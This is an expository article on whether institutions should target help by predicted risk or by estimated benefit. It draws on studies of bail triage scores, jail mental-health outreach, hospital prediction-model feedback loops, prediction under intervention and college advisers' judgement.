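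Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, simulated medical trials to compare two ways of estimating each patient's benefit:

- Risk modelling predicts each patient's baseline risk from their characteristics, then estimates how the treatment effect changes with that one number.
- Effect modelling lets each characteristic change the treatment effect separately.

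With the six characteristics in the simulations, risk modelling estimates 11 coefficients, and effect modelling estimates 14 if every characteristic affects both the outcome and the response to treatment. Risk modelling is also more restrictive, because it assumes that a characteristic matters for the benefit only as much as it matters for the risk.

The size of the trial mattered most. With 500 patients, risk modelling estimated benefit more accurately in most scenarios and equally accurately in the rest. With 2,000, it was still more accurate in most scenarios. With 5,000, effect modelling was more accurate in about half of them and risk modelling in about a quarter. Effect modelling was also more accurate in larger trials if some characteristic, such as a gene that affects only how a drug works, changed the response to treatment without affecting baseline risk. Philipona and colleagues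 expect such characteristics to be rare. They tested only models based on logistic regression, so the sample sizes at which one method becomes more accurate than the other may differ for machine learning methods.

These results support using predicted risk to estimate benefit, as the simple model of the reminders did, but not treating the highest-risk people first. If a treatment helps high-risk patients less, risk modelling can show this, and a doctor who follows its estimates would treat those patients last.

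Predictions of who benefits most also depend on how benefit is assumed to vary with risk. A model that assumes the same change in odds for everyone worked well for the reminders. But Philipona and colleagues show that if a drug halves every patient's risk, this model would wrongly predict that the patients at highest risk gain very little. They argue that baseline risk affects how much patients benefit in many clinical situations, and cite a reanalysis of 32 large trials that found substantial differences in effect between patients at different levels of risk.

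### Unemployment, poverty and heart disease

In the United States, unemployment offices score people claiming unemployment insurance on how long they are likely to claim it, or on how likely they are to use up their entitlement. People with high scores must take part in employment and training services. Liu and colleagues describe a study of this system by Black and colleagues (2003), whose model predicted the length of claims better than earlier models in other states. It used more information about each person and predicted a length of time instead of a yes or no. But predicted length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so a better forecast would have done little to get the services to the people who gained most from them.

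An employment office can also use such a forecast to give priority to people with better prospects. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) discusses an Austrian tool that predicted less success in the job market for women and people without Austrian citizenship, and therefore gave them lower priority for training. The data protection authority stopped it. A federal court later overturned that decision, but by then the data no longer existed. The American offices gave priority to people with poor prospects, and the prediction alone does not determine which group should come first.

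Programmes that give cash to poor households often choose them with a proxy means test, which predicts poverty from easily seen features such as a thatched roof. Haushofer and colleagues (2022) call this "targeting on deprivation" and compare it with "targeting on impact", which means choosing households by the estimated effect of the money. The two could conflict badly, because the poorest household may gain less extra income from a payment than a slightly richer one and still need the money more.

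Doctors face the same choice in preventing heart disease. Sirota and colleagues (2025) compare treating patients by predicted cardiovascular risk with treating them by estimated benefit. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) make the same comparison for high blood pressure, calling the two approaches "high-risk" and "high-benefit".

### Outreach to people leaving jail

An institution can test whether benefit rises with risk by offering help to people at several levels of risk. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues did this in Johnson County, Kansas (*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, 2025), using a model that predicts who will return to jail within a year. At any time, about 8,000 county residents had been in jail in the previous three years and had some record of mental health needs. The county's crisis team could contact 100 of them a month.

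The researchers first assigned people at random to a group that might get outreach or to a control group. Each month they chose 40 people from the very top of the risk ranking, 40 at random from the middle fifth and 20 at random from the bottom two fifths. They suspected that people at the top might have needs too great for a phone call and a visit to make much difference, and that people at moderate risk would gain more. The crisis team didn't know which tier each person came from.

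The results suggested the opposite. In the control group, more than half the people in the top tier went back to jail within a year. The table compares them with people in the same tier who were chosen for outreach, whether or not the team reached them.

| Outcome over a year, top tier | Without outreach | Change with outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used county mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
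| Entered a county mental health programme | 10% | +4.5 points | 0.10 |
| Needed an ambulance | 17% | −2.9 points | 0.37 |
| Arrested | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | 0.08 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if outreach had no effect. Use of mental health services also rose in the lower tiers, but by less. The effects there on arrests, bookings and days in jail were small and did not all go in the same direction.

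Only the rise in service use is clear. The fall in jail bookings, the outcome the model was built to predict, could easily be due to chance. Partway through the trial, the pandemic reduced bookings by about 40%, and because of it the crisis team's second contact became a letter instead of a visit. The paper's text gives 3,221 participants, but its breakdown by tier and group adds up to 1,523, of whom 508 were in the top tier. The trial also took people from the very top of the risk ranking and from the middle fifth, but few from in between. Still, it gives some support to contacting the highest-risk people first, and none to the idea that the programme could not help them.

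### Supervision before trial

In Cook County, Illinois, supervised release before trial means electronic monitoring, so it is not simply a form of help. For a time, the county used a table that combined two risk scores, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, to recommend supervision for people with high scores, though judges could disagree.

Liu and colleagues estimated how much supervision reduced missed court dates. It seemed to work slightly better for people at higher risk, so within a racial group the table tended to select the people supervision helped most. But among people with similar risk scores, the effect was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants. A single risk threshold therefore led to recommendations to supervise some people whom supervision helped less than it would have helped others below the threshold.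 The estimates come from past decisions, not a trial, and Liu and colleagues do not think they are enough to settle what the county should do.

Zhou's analysis of the same county adds a step, because the county controls the recommendation and the judge makes the decision. If recommending supervision affects court attendance only by changing what the judge does, its effect on a person with records x is

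κ(x) × τ(x)

where κ(x) is how much the recommendation raises the chance of supervision and τ(x) is how much supervision changes the chance of missing court. If a recommendation makes supervision 30 points more likely, and supervision makes a missed court date 10 points less likely, then the recommendation reduces missed court dates by only 3 points. A benefit rule for recommendations has to take account of both numbers.

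Zhou then searched for a better table of the same kind. The new table had to recommend supervision for about the same share of people, 18%, and if it recommended supervision at one pair of scores, it also had to do so at higher ones. Zhou counted a missed court date as five times as bad as supervising one person. Under the county's table, the share of defendants supervised differed between groups by up to 5.7 percentage points. Under the new table, it differed by at most 2.5 points, although Zhou gave fairness no weight in the search. Separate tables for different ages reduced the largest difference slightly further, to 2.2 or 2.3 points.

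These are worst-case figures because everyone with the same scores had received the same recommendation, so Zhou had to bound how judges might respond to a different one. The analysis covers only released defendants and assumes that the records include whatever influenced both the judges' decisions and court attendance, though Zhou found a similar gap, 2.6 points, after allowing for some unrecorded influences.

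A benefit rule can also widen gaps. Zhou studied reminders to renew benefits under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Among nonwhite recipients, those who responded to reminders were less often the ones who would gain most from the benefits. Choosing whom to remind without a fairness constraint therefore opened a substantial gap in access.

### Triage scores

Cash bail raises the same problem as supervision. A judge who sees that a defendant is likely to be rearrested if released doesn't learn whether bail would prevent it. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose a score that covers the outcome both with and without bail.

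Defendants fall into four kinds, depending on whether they would be rearrested if released and whether they would be if given cash bail. Nobody can tell for certain which kind a given person is.

| Kind of defendant | After release | After cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Not rearrested | Not rearrested |
| Preventable | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
| Backlash | Not rearrested | Rearrested |
| Hopeless | Rearrested | Rearrested |

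In the paper, "hopeless" means people who would be rearrested either way. A risk score gives the chance that a person is either preventable or hopeless, without separating the two. A triage score would give the chance that the person belongs to each of the four groups.

To get from there to a decision, someone has to set a value, or utility, on each decision for each kind of person. In a simple version, a rearrest after release costs 1, imposing bail costs c, and a rearrest after bail costs a further k. If c = 0.3, the values are:

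| Kind of defendant | Release | Cash bail, if k = 1 | Cash bail, if k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Preventable | −1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Backlash | 0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Hopeless | −1 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

Averaging over people with the same records, bail is the better choice if

E[Y(0) | X] − k × E[Y(1) | X] > c

This is the risk rule if k = 0 and the benefit rule if k = 1. So a judge who follows a risk score acts as if a rearrest after bail did no harm. Suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of rearrest after release and a 45% chance after bail. Under the risk rule the judge imposes bail, because 50% is above the 30% threshold. Under the benefit rule the judge releases the defendant, because bail would lower the risk by only 5 points.

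Imai and colleagues also allow for regret, so the value of a decision can include a second part that depends on what would have happened under the other decision. For instance, a judge might count bail as worse if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble without it. The two parts have to add together without interacting, and Imai and colleagues call such utilities additive.

Utilities need to be additive because nobody can observe how many people of each kind there are. Suppose 30% of a group would be rearrested after release and 30% after bail. Perhaps 30% are hopeless and the rest safe, so bail changes nothing. Or perhaps 30% are preventable and another 30% are backlash, so bail prevents as many rearrests as it causes. Outcome data can't distinguish these cases, but with additive utilities the average value of each decision is the same in both. However, additive utilities don't let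 a judge put a special penalty on backlash alone, for example because the judge thinks it worse to cause a crime than to fail to prevent one.

With only two decisions and two outcomes, any choice that regret leads to could also come from ordinary utilities. In Imai and colleagues' version, regret changes the threshold. If regret has the same weight as the outcome itself and c is still 0.3, the threshold rises from 30% to 65% under the risk rule. It falls from 30 points to 15 under the benefit rule, where the judge also regrets a release if bail would have prevented the defendant's rearrest. With more than two decisions, regret can express preferences that ordinary utilities can't.

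Imai and colleagues applied the method to 9,855 cases from a trial in four Utah counties, where judges saw a standard set of risk scores for a random selection of defendants. They compared decisions made with and without the scores under different values of c, k and the weight of regret. Which decisions were better depended on these values, and for some combinations the data didn't favour either group. Decisions made with the scores looked better as the cost assigned to bail rose, because judges imposed bail more often without the scores.

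They also used the data to find the best simple decision rule for each combination of values. With missed court dates as the outcome and a little weight on regret, raising k from zero, which moves from a risk score to a triage score, led the best rule to call for much less bail.

These estimates depend on the researchers having all the information that affected both the judges' decisions and the outcomes. That is more plausible in Utah than in most places, because the judges held no hearing and decided from written files, which the researchers obtained. Imai and colleagues developed a way to evaluate decisions and left building a triage score to future work, so no court has a working score from this study.

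### Priority for the people in most need

Someone could accept every estimate of benefit and still choose the risk rule because they believe the people in the worst position have the strongest claim to help. Liu and colleagues consider this a good reason in some fields. The risk rule also fits common ideas about who deserves help, so a public agency may find it easier to defend than a ranking by estimated response. Liu and colleagues object when an agency assumes the risk rule is also the efficient one, and want the agency to argue for it on moral grounds.

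Official guidance on pretrial release doesn't settle the question either. Liu and colleagues quote one passage calling for the least restrictive conditions that reasonably assure court appearance and public safety. Choosing those conditions requires knowing their effects. Another passage says limited resources should go to the people with the highest need, meaning those least likely to succeed.

In the college example, if the college moves 100 mentoring places from group C to group A, the highest-risk group, it keeps 5 students with those places instead of 15. It should do so only if keeping one student in group A matters more than keeping three in group C. An agency that is willing to say how much more it matters to help people in greater need doesn't have to choose between the two rules. It can multiply each person's expected benefit by a weight that rises with need.

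Giving priority to the worst-off also depends on identifying them correctly. Many American cities have used an assessment called the VI-SPDAT to decide who gets scarce housing support. Raji and colleagues describe its score as the chance that a person will become homeless again within two years without more support. A caseworker spends about an hour asking questions, many of them on sensitive subjects. The tool dates from 2013 and spread after the federal housing department required cities to assess people in a standard way. Its developer, OrgCode, never had the resources to support it on that scale. Later evaluations found that it could miss how vulnerable some people were and that some groups had worse outcomes, and OrgCode announced that cities should phase it out.

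If a programme does little for the people at highest risk, the programme may need to change. Raji and colleagues suggest that these people may need more intensive help than it offers. Rodolfa and colleagues consider what would follow if later work found that Johnson County's outreach helps people at moderate risk more. The county would then have to decide how much to spend on designing something new for the people at highest risk and how much on reaching as many people as possible with its existing help.

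## Why can a model trained on past cases mislead about what to do next?

The risk rule requires an estimate of what would happen to each person without help, and the benefit rule also requires an estimate of what would happen with it. Past records show only what happened to people with the help, if any, that they received, and institutions tend to help the people they worry about most. A model trained on these records can predict outcomes accurately and still lead staff to help the wrong people.

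### How a rescue turns into a low score

Suppose a hospital looks after 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are bleeding internally and 100 are very old and frail. Bleeding lowers haemoglobin, the blood protein that carries oxygen. Staff watch for low haemoglobin, and doctors give a transfusion to patients who have it.

| Group | Patients | Deaths within a day if nobody acts | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
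| Bleeding | 100 | 40 | 2 |
| Very old and frail | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 8 | 8 |

A developer who trains a model on these records sees only the last column. The 38 people saved by transfusions count as survivors, just like patients who were never in danger. The model therefore gives a bleeding patient a 2% risk and a frail one a 10% risk. Both figures are correct for this hospital and will match next year's records as long as doctors keep giving transfusions.

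Now suppose the hospital stops watching haemoglobin and sends staff to anyone with a score above 5%. The staff visit the frail patients, for whom they can do little, and 38 more people die if nobody else notices the bleeding.

*The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to existing hospital alarms. An early warning system detects abnormal vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, so that a doctor can come in time. Researchers often report, using past records, that machine learning models predict death better than these systems do. But the systems were running while those patients were in hospital, so every patient an alarm helped to save counts as a false alarm in the records. If a system warned only about patients whom treatment could save, and always in time, patients who set it off would die less often than the rest.

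### Haemoglobin and age at King's College Hospital

To show the paradox in real data, Logan Ellis and colleagues used records from King's College Hospital in London to test how well haemoglobin and age, each used alone, predicted death within 24 hours. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, and age did far better. They ask whether a doctor called to an anaemic patient there should go and see the oldest person on the ward instead.

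The result shows that a measurement nobody can act on can predict better than one doctors can act on, but it doesn't show that transfusions are why haemoglobin predicted so badly. Many people live with mild anaemia for years, so haemoglobin might be a weak predictor of death within a day even if nobody were treated. The comparison also tested each measurement separately, whereas a real model combines many, and some of those might reveal that a patient is bleeding.

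A model could still mislead about whether to transfuse even if its data included past transfusions. Doctors give blood to the patients who seem sickest, so transfused patients may die more often even if the blood helps. A transfusion also changes the next haemoglobin reading, which influences the next decision about treatment.

Logan Ellis and colleagues suggest that a model should instead detect when a patient enters a "risk state", a latent state like those in Liu and colleagues' theory, and prompt a doctor to assess the patient. They hope this would help separate reversible from irreversible decline. They haven't tested the idea, and a model would still have to infer the state from records of patients who were being treated.

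*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the 1990s, when researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of death, so that hospitals could treat them at home. In the records, patients with asthma had a low risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. A hospital that sent them home because of that prediction would have withdrawn the treatment that probably kept their risk low.

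### Predictions that make themselves come true

Harm from a hospital's model can also go unnoticed, because the model may seem to be working. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. Experts advise it to treat fewer people because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows and keeps radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

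Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with faster ones. The model gives them survival chances of 70% and 40% respectively, and the centre treats anyone above 50%. Radiotherapy does not change survival for patients with slow tumours, but raises it from 20% to 40% for the others.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours: alive at six months | 70 | 70 |
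| Fast tumours: alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

When the model decides who is treated, twenty more patients die within six months than when everyone is treated, yet its AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC is the share of pairs of a survivor and a patient who died that the model ranks correctly, with a tie counted as half. When everyone is treated, 110 patients survive and 90 die, which makes 9,900 pairs. The model ranks 4,200 of them correctly and ties on 4,500, which gives 6,450/9,900 = 0.65. When the model decides, there are again 9,900 pairs, and it ranks 5,600 correctly and ties on 3,700, which gives 7,450/9,900 = 0.75. The AUC rises because withdrawing treatment from the patients with the worse prognosis widens the gap in survival between the two groups, which makes deaths easier to predict.

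Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once it guides treatment. They prove that this always happens if a treatment helps some patients, harms none, and goes only to those with a good predicted outcome. It doesn't matter how accurate the model was to begin with. Whether a rising AUC is bad news depends on whom the hospital treated before:

| Treated before | Treated after | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
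|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Good prognosis only | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Good prognosis only | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High risk only | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High risk only | Harm | Benefit |

When doctors act on a model's warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicts, the model can look less accurate. Suppose 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk, and doctors start giving the first group a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks but lowers the model's AUC from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might switch it off.

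These results assume only two kinds of patient and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, a case van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to future work. They offer the table for judging models already in use, and recommend testing new ones in a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model. Their cancer centre is hypothetical, but doctors follow a similar policy when they use the Manchester score in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. Whether that harms patients depends on how much treatment would have helped them, which the score does not estimate.

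### When a calibrated model has changed nothing

Checking calibration seems to offer more protection. The cancer centre's model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 20% did after the policy changed, so anyone who compared the two figures would see that something was wrong.

The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on newer data. The retrained model gives patients with fast tumours a 20% chance, which is correct for patients who get no radiotherapy. These patients still fall below the 50% treatment threshold and go untreated, so the new model is as well calibrated as the original was when everyone received treatment. Its AUC is also higher, at 0.75.

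*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same spiral with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical example, a model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so these patients don't get it, and they die. When the model is retrained five years later, it predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. By then ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital has no records that could show it.

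Good calibration before and after deployment does not prove that a model improved outcomes. Suppose 40% of patients with a predicted survival of 40% survived before the hospital used the model, and 40% still do afterwards. Then either their treatment did not change, or the change made no difference to their survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this as a theorem and conclude that a model calibrated in both periods is useless for treatment decisions.

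That conclusion doesn't always hold, because patients can benefit when a hospital withdraws a treatment that doesn't help. They avoid the side effects, and the outcome stays as predicted. Kleinberg and colleagues' forecasts of death among candidates for joint replacement would work this way. Avoiding a futile operation spares the patient a painful recovery but doesn't change when they die, so the forecast stays calibrated. The theorem is a good warning when the hospital wants to change the outcome that the model predicts. Even then, it assumes that every kind of patient has a different score. If several kinds share a score, gains for some could cancel out losses for others, and the model would remain calibrated.

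### Accuracy that falls because the model works

A successful warning model tends to lose accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If staff respond to a high score by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure never drops, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Lenert and colleagues called this "prediction decay" in a 2019 article on prognostic models.

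Retraining makes this worse because the new data include patients whom staff rescued after the model flagged them. In the ward example, a model that correctly flagged bleeding patients would score them at 2% after retraining and stop flagging them.

In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues used the records of 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to simulate how acting on models' predictions affects the models' performance. They set each mortality model to catch 90% of the patients who would die, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* reports that specificity fell by 9 to 39% after a single retraining. It fell by 8 to 15% for a mortality model built after the hospital had begun using a model for kidney injury. When both models started at once, each reduced the other's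 effective accuracy by 1 to 28%. So when a hospital acts on one model's predictions, it can make the data less reliable for another model.

These losses come from a simulation in which the researchers chose how often staff responded and how well treatment worked. In a real hospital, the loss would depend on both. One remedy, as Eskenazi notes in *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, is to track which patients' care a model influenced, so that developers can treat their outcomes differently. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest recording how often staff follow the model's advice. If accuracy falls while staff usually follow the advice, the model may be succeeding, but if they ignore it, the model has probably become a worse predictor.

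### Predictions that outlast a reform

A model can mislead because conditions have changed for reasons unrelated to the model. In a 2018 article on bail reform, Logan Koepke and David Robinson used the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that reflect conditions a reform has since ended. They were concerned that courts were adopting risk tools trained on old cases while also introducing measures, such as text message reminders, that make people more likely to come to court.

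Suppose a court's policy is to release anyone with less than a 20% chance of missing a hearing. In past years, 25% of defendants with a certain record missed one. Hearing reminders then cut the rate to 15%. A tool trained on those past years still predicts 25% for these defendants, so a judge who follows it detains people whom the court's policy would release. The tool may still rank defendants in the right order, so its AUC may barely change even though its risk estimates are too high.

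Later data may not correct the mistake either. Detained defendants can't miss a hearing, so the court never learns that 85% of the group would have come. If judges release some of them anyway, someone could find the mistake by checking calibration by group.

### Repeating what the doctor already suspects

Past actions can also enter a model through its inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test for lactate, and the order goes into the patient's record. A model that uses the record may then give a higher risk partly because the doctor is worried. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from data leakage, in which a developer accidentally uses information from after the prediction. The order is already in the record when the model runs, so standard checks for leakage don't catch the problem.

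One example is an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical records company Epic supplies to hospitals. Its AUC was 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment lowered it to 0.47, which is no better than chance. Much of the model's modest accuracy therefore came from predictions made when staff were already acting.

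An updated version did much better. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when evaluators used predictions up to the onset of sepsis, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when they stopped at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Evaluators should therefore measure how much each model depends on doctors' suspicions.

Cutting off the later predictions also changes which patients remain and how many of them get sepsis, so Yang and colleagues caution against treating the whole drop as the contribution of clinical judgement. A doctor may also have been worried for an hour before ordering anything, so even the earlier predictions may reflect that worry, for example through more frequent checks of vital signs. Deleting orders from the inputs would not remove such clues.

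There is evidence that administrative data and records of what the care team did can predict outcomes well on their own. Across about 42.9 million hospital stays, models that used only these data, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed nearly as well as published models that used full medical records.

Such a model can still help a hospital sort patients whom staff have already begun to investigate. It does little for a doctor who hasn't noticed anything yet. It may also perform worst on an understaffed ward, where nobody has ordered the tests it depends on. Yang and colleagues advise developers to decide at what stage of care staff should use the model, choose an observable sign of suspicion, test the model only on predictions made before that sign, and then repeat the test with other signs.

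### Estimating the risk under each option

A decision-maker needs to know the person's risk under each available action, E[Y(a) | X] for every action a. Statisticians call this prediction under intervention. The treatment effect, on which the benefit rule is based, provides part of this information, but van Geloven and colleagues point out that the separate risks are more informative for a patient. A drug that lowers risk by 5 percentage points may matter more to someone whose risk falls from 6% to 1% than to someone whose risk falls from 60% to 55%. Sometimes one of the risks is enough, so if a patient's risk would be very low without treatment, the decision-maker may not need to know how well the treatment works.

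Their guidance, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, warns that three common ways of building a model don't provide these risks.

Some developers include the treatment as a predictor, which tempts users to compare a patient's predicted risk with and without it. PREDICT, a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke, gives a five-year risk of 15% for one 75-year-old smoker who takes blood pressure drugs. Changing the drug entry from "yes" to "no" lowers her predicted risk to 11%, but stopping the drugs would not protect her. The prediction falls because people who take the drugs tend to have been diagnosed with high blood pressure, and the model doesn't include that diagnosis.

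Some models are trained only on patients who had the treatment, or only on those who did not. A review of models for ECMO found that all 58 studies included only patients who had received it, though the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should. Those models describe patients whom doctors had already judged suitable, and a new patient may not resemble them.

Most prediction models ignore treatment, so they estimate risk under current care. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when they discuss statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), does not account for people in its data who started taking statins later. A person may therefore get a low score because similar people took statins, the treatment the score is meant to help decide on.

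### Jane's options

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents models built with records from 4 million people in the United Kingdom and illustrates them with an invented patient, Jane. She is 65 and has type 2 diabetes, a systolic blood pressure of 140, a body mass index (BMI) of 30 and high cholesterol. An ordinary model estimates her ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke at 17.7% with blood pressure drugs and 15.3% without, the same reversal as in PREDICT.

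One way to correct this is to set the drugs' effect in the model to the value found in randomised trials and estimate everything else from the records. Jane's predicted risk is then 17.3% without the drugs and 12.8% with them.

If the drugs have lowered her blood pressure to 120 by her next appointment three months later, the model gives 15.0% and 11.1%. It has counted the benefit twice, once because she takes the drugs and once because her blood pressure is lower. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to enter her pre-treatment blood pressure, so both estimates stay the same.

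To compare many options, they combine an ordinary forecast for the first visit with a causal model of any changes after it. The causal model covers blood pressure, cholesterol and BMI. Each extra point of blood pressure, for example, multiplies the hazard, the rate at which people develop the disease, by 1.025. Lowering Jane's blood pressure by 20 points divides her hazard by 1.025²⁰, or about 1.64, which leaves 61% of it. Her first forecast is 16.9%, so her new risk is roughly

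1 − (1 − 0.169)^0.61 ≈ 10.7%

| Option | Jane's ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 16.9% |
| Diet that lowers her BMI from 30 to 25 | 15.2% |
| Blood pressure drugs, reaching 130 | 13.5% |
| Statins | 12.6% |
| Blood pressure drugs, reaching 120 | 10.7% |
| Everything, with all three factors at healthy levels | 6.2% |

This table gives Jane and her doctor actions to choose between, which a single risk score does not. None of these actions is sufficient in Liu and colleagues' sense, because none would bring her risk close to zero.

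### What the estimates depend on

Jane's figures are only as good as several causal assumptions:

- The trial effects apply to the people in the records. Trials often admit a narrower group of patients.
- The model includes every route by which an action affects the disease. The main analysis assumes that statins work only through the three measured factors.
- Two actions that lower blood pressure by the same amount prevent the same amount of disease by doing so, whether they are pills or exercise.
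- Without treatment, Jane's blood pressure, cholesterol and weight would stay as they were at the first visit.

Estimating treatment effects from records instead of taking them from trials requires another assumption, that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. It also requires enough comparable people who took each option.

The results are hard to check because nobody can observe Jane's risk under two options at once. In Sperrin and colleagues' main tests, predicted and observed risks were close, but the "observed" outcomes under a different treatment were calculated using the same trial effects that the model uses, so these tests can't be used to check whether those effects are right. A more independent test used people who kept to one treatment for years, weighted to represent everyone else. The model looked miscalibrated in that test,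 but too few people had kept to one treatment, and when the researchers used the same method to estimate the drugs' effects, the effects came out reversed. They attribute the reversal to unrecorded differences between treated and untreated people, so the test was too flawed to be evidence for or against the model.

The guidance by van Geloven and colleagues focuses on making such assumptions explicit. Developers should define the patients for whom every option is possible, the moment of decision, and the treatment under which each predicted risk holds. They should also explain how doctors chose treatments in the data and how the model accounts for those choices. Including this information in the model's documentation could help users see that a score describes risk under current care.

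In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so ordinary prediction methods can estimate the risk under each option. But trials often recruit too few people for individual predictions, and their strict entry rules leave out many of the patients doctors later treat. When a treatment lasts for years, some people also stop taking it or drop out of the trial, and researchers then need the same causal methods and assumptions as they do with ordinary records.

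## What do human decision-makers add between a score and an action?

Few institutions can show their staff anything like Jane's table of options. Most show one score and expect an adviser, doctor, judge or caseworker to work out what to do about it. If a skilled professional can do that, a model that predicts only the outcome is good enough, because it only has to identify the people at risk.

That gives the professional four jobs:

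- finding out why this person is at risk
- choosing the action that suits the cause
- using information that the model doesn't have
- carrying out the action, or getting someone else to do it

How much human decision-makers add depends on how often they identify the cause of the risk correctly. The two students each had a 40% chance of leaving college, one because of long working hours and the other because of missing calculus. An adviser who always finds the cause lowers their average chance of leaving to 19%. One who always mixes up the two causes lowers it only to 38%, and one who is right 80% of the time lowers it to about 23%. Sending both students to tutoring without asking any questions would lower it to 28%, so the adviser's judgement improves on that rule only if it is right more than about 53% of the time.

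### What advisers know that the records don't contain

In a trial at eleven colleges that began in 2016, specially trained advisers reviewed each student's degree plan, used software that flagged students at academic risk, and stepped in early when something went wrong. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied the logs of the trial's five advisers at Georgia State University. For each of their 5,269 meetings, the advisers recorded which of 20 listed interventions they had used, such as correcting a class schedule or suggesting career counselling.

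In one real case, a student told an adviser about a medical condition that made it hard to walk long distances. The adviser planned a schedule of classes that were close together and fitted the student's interests, and the student got high grades that semester. No risk model trained on the college's records would have recommended this schedule.

Schechtman and colleagues call an adviser's action "expertly targeted" if (1) it improves the student's outcome, (2) the adviser chose it because of something missing from the algorithm's data, and (3) it works better for this student because of that same thing. Recommending the same course to everybody fails the second condition, and recommending a course in which everyone gets an A fails the third.

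They prove that records of actions and outcomes can't establish whether an action was expertly targeted. If students who received an intervention did better than similar students who didn't, the intervention may have helped them, or the advisers may have picked students who were going to do well anyway. So the researchers tested whether, among students with nearly the same records, knowing what the adviser did helps predict how the student fared. This is a weaker condition than expert targeting, but it must hold if advisers are targeting expertly, unless two effects happen to cancel out exactly.

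One study tested whether advisers' choices contained information that students' records lacked. It paired students with similar records and randomly swapped the advisers' interventions within pairs many times. If interventions were more closely linked to outcomes in the real data than in almost all the swapped versions, the advisers' choices contained this extra information.

Five of the 20 interventions passed the test. These five accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions that advisers logged, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of interventions were potentially expertly targeted. The estimate is generous because it counts every use of those five. Two of them, developing a degree plan and recommending a schedule, were associated with better results, but students who ask for help with next term's schedule probably already intend to come back. The other three, which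 include discussing problems with a student's progress, were associated with worse results. The advisers may have been helping students who were already in trouble, or their help may have done harm, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The test also used only what the university knew about students when they enrolled, such as high school grades. If an adviser looked up a failed college course, that would have counted as information the algorithm lacked, though an early warning model could easily include it. The test therefore probably exaggerates what only a human could know.

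The advisers' written comments are more direct evidence, because they describe how personal circumstances, money troubles and career goals affected the advice. Comments were optional, though, and the advisers left only 1,888. The trial can't show how much the advisers' judgement mattered, because the control group had ordinary advisers and the programme changed several things at once. The programme also produced significant gains at only one of the eleven colleges, Georgia State.

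### Predicting better and choosing better

Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas for decades. Paul Meehl drew attention to the comparison in a 1954 book, and in 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined the results of 136 studies, many of them in medicine and psychology. The formulas usually matched or beat the experts, who did clearly better in only a small minority of studies. *Human versus Machine*, a working paper on a national college advising programme, reports an exception in which advisers slightly outperformed an algorithm at predicting what quality of college high-achieving, lower-income students would enrol in.

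These studies compare only forecasts, which researchers can check by waiting. They don't test who knows what each action would do, so they don't show that formulas should choose the action too. A doctor who forecasts deaths badly may still know which drug works, which a formula may not include even if it forecasts deaths very well.

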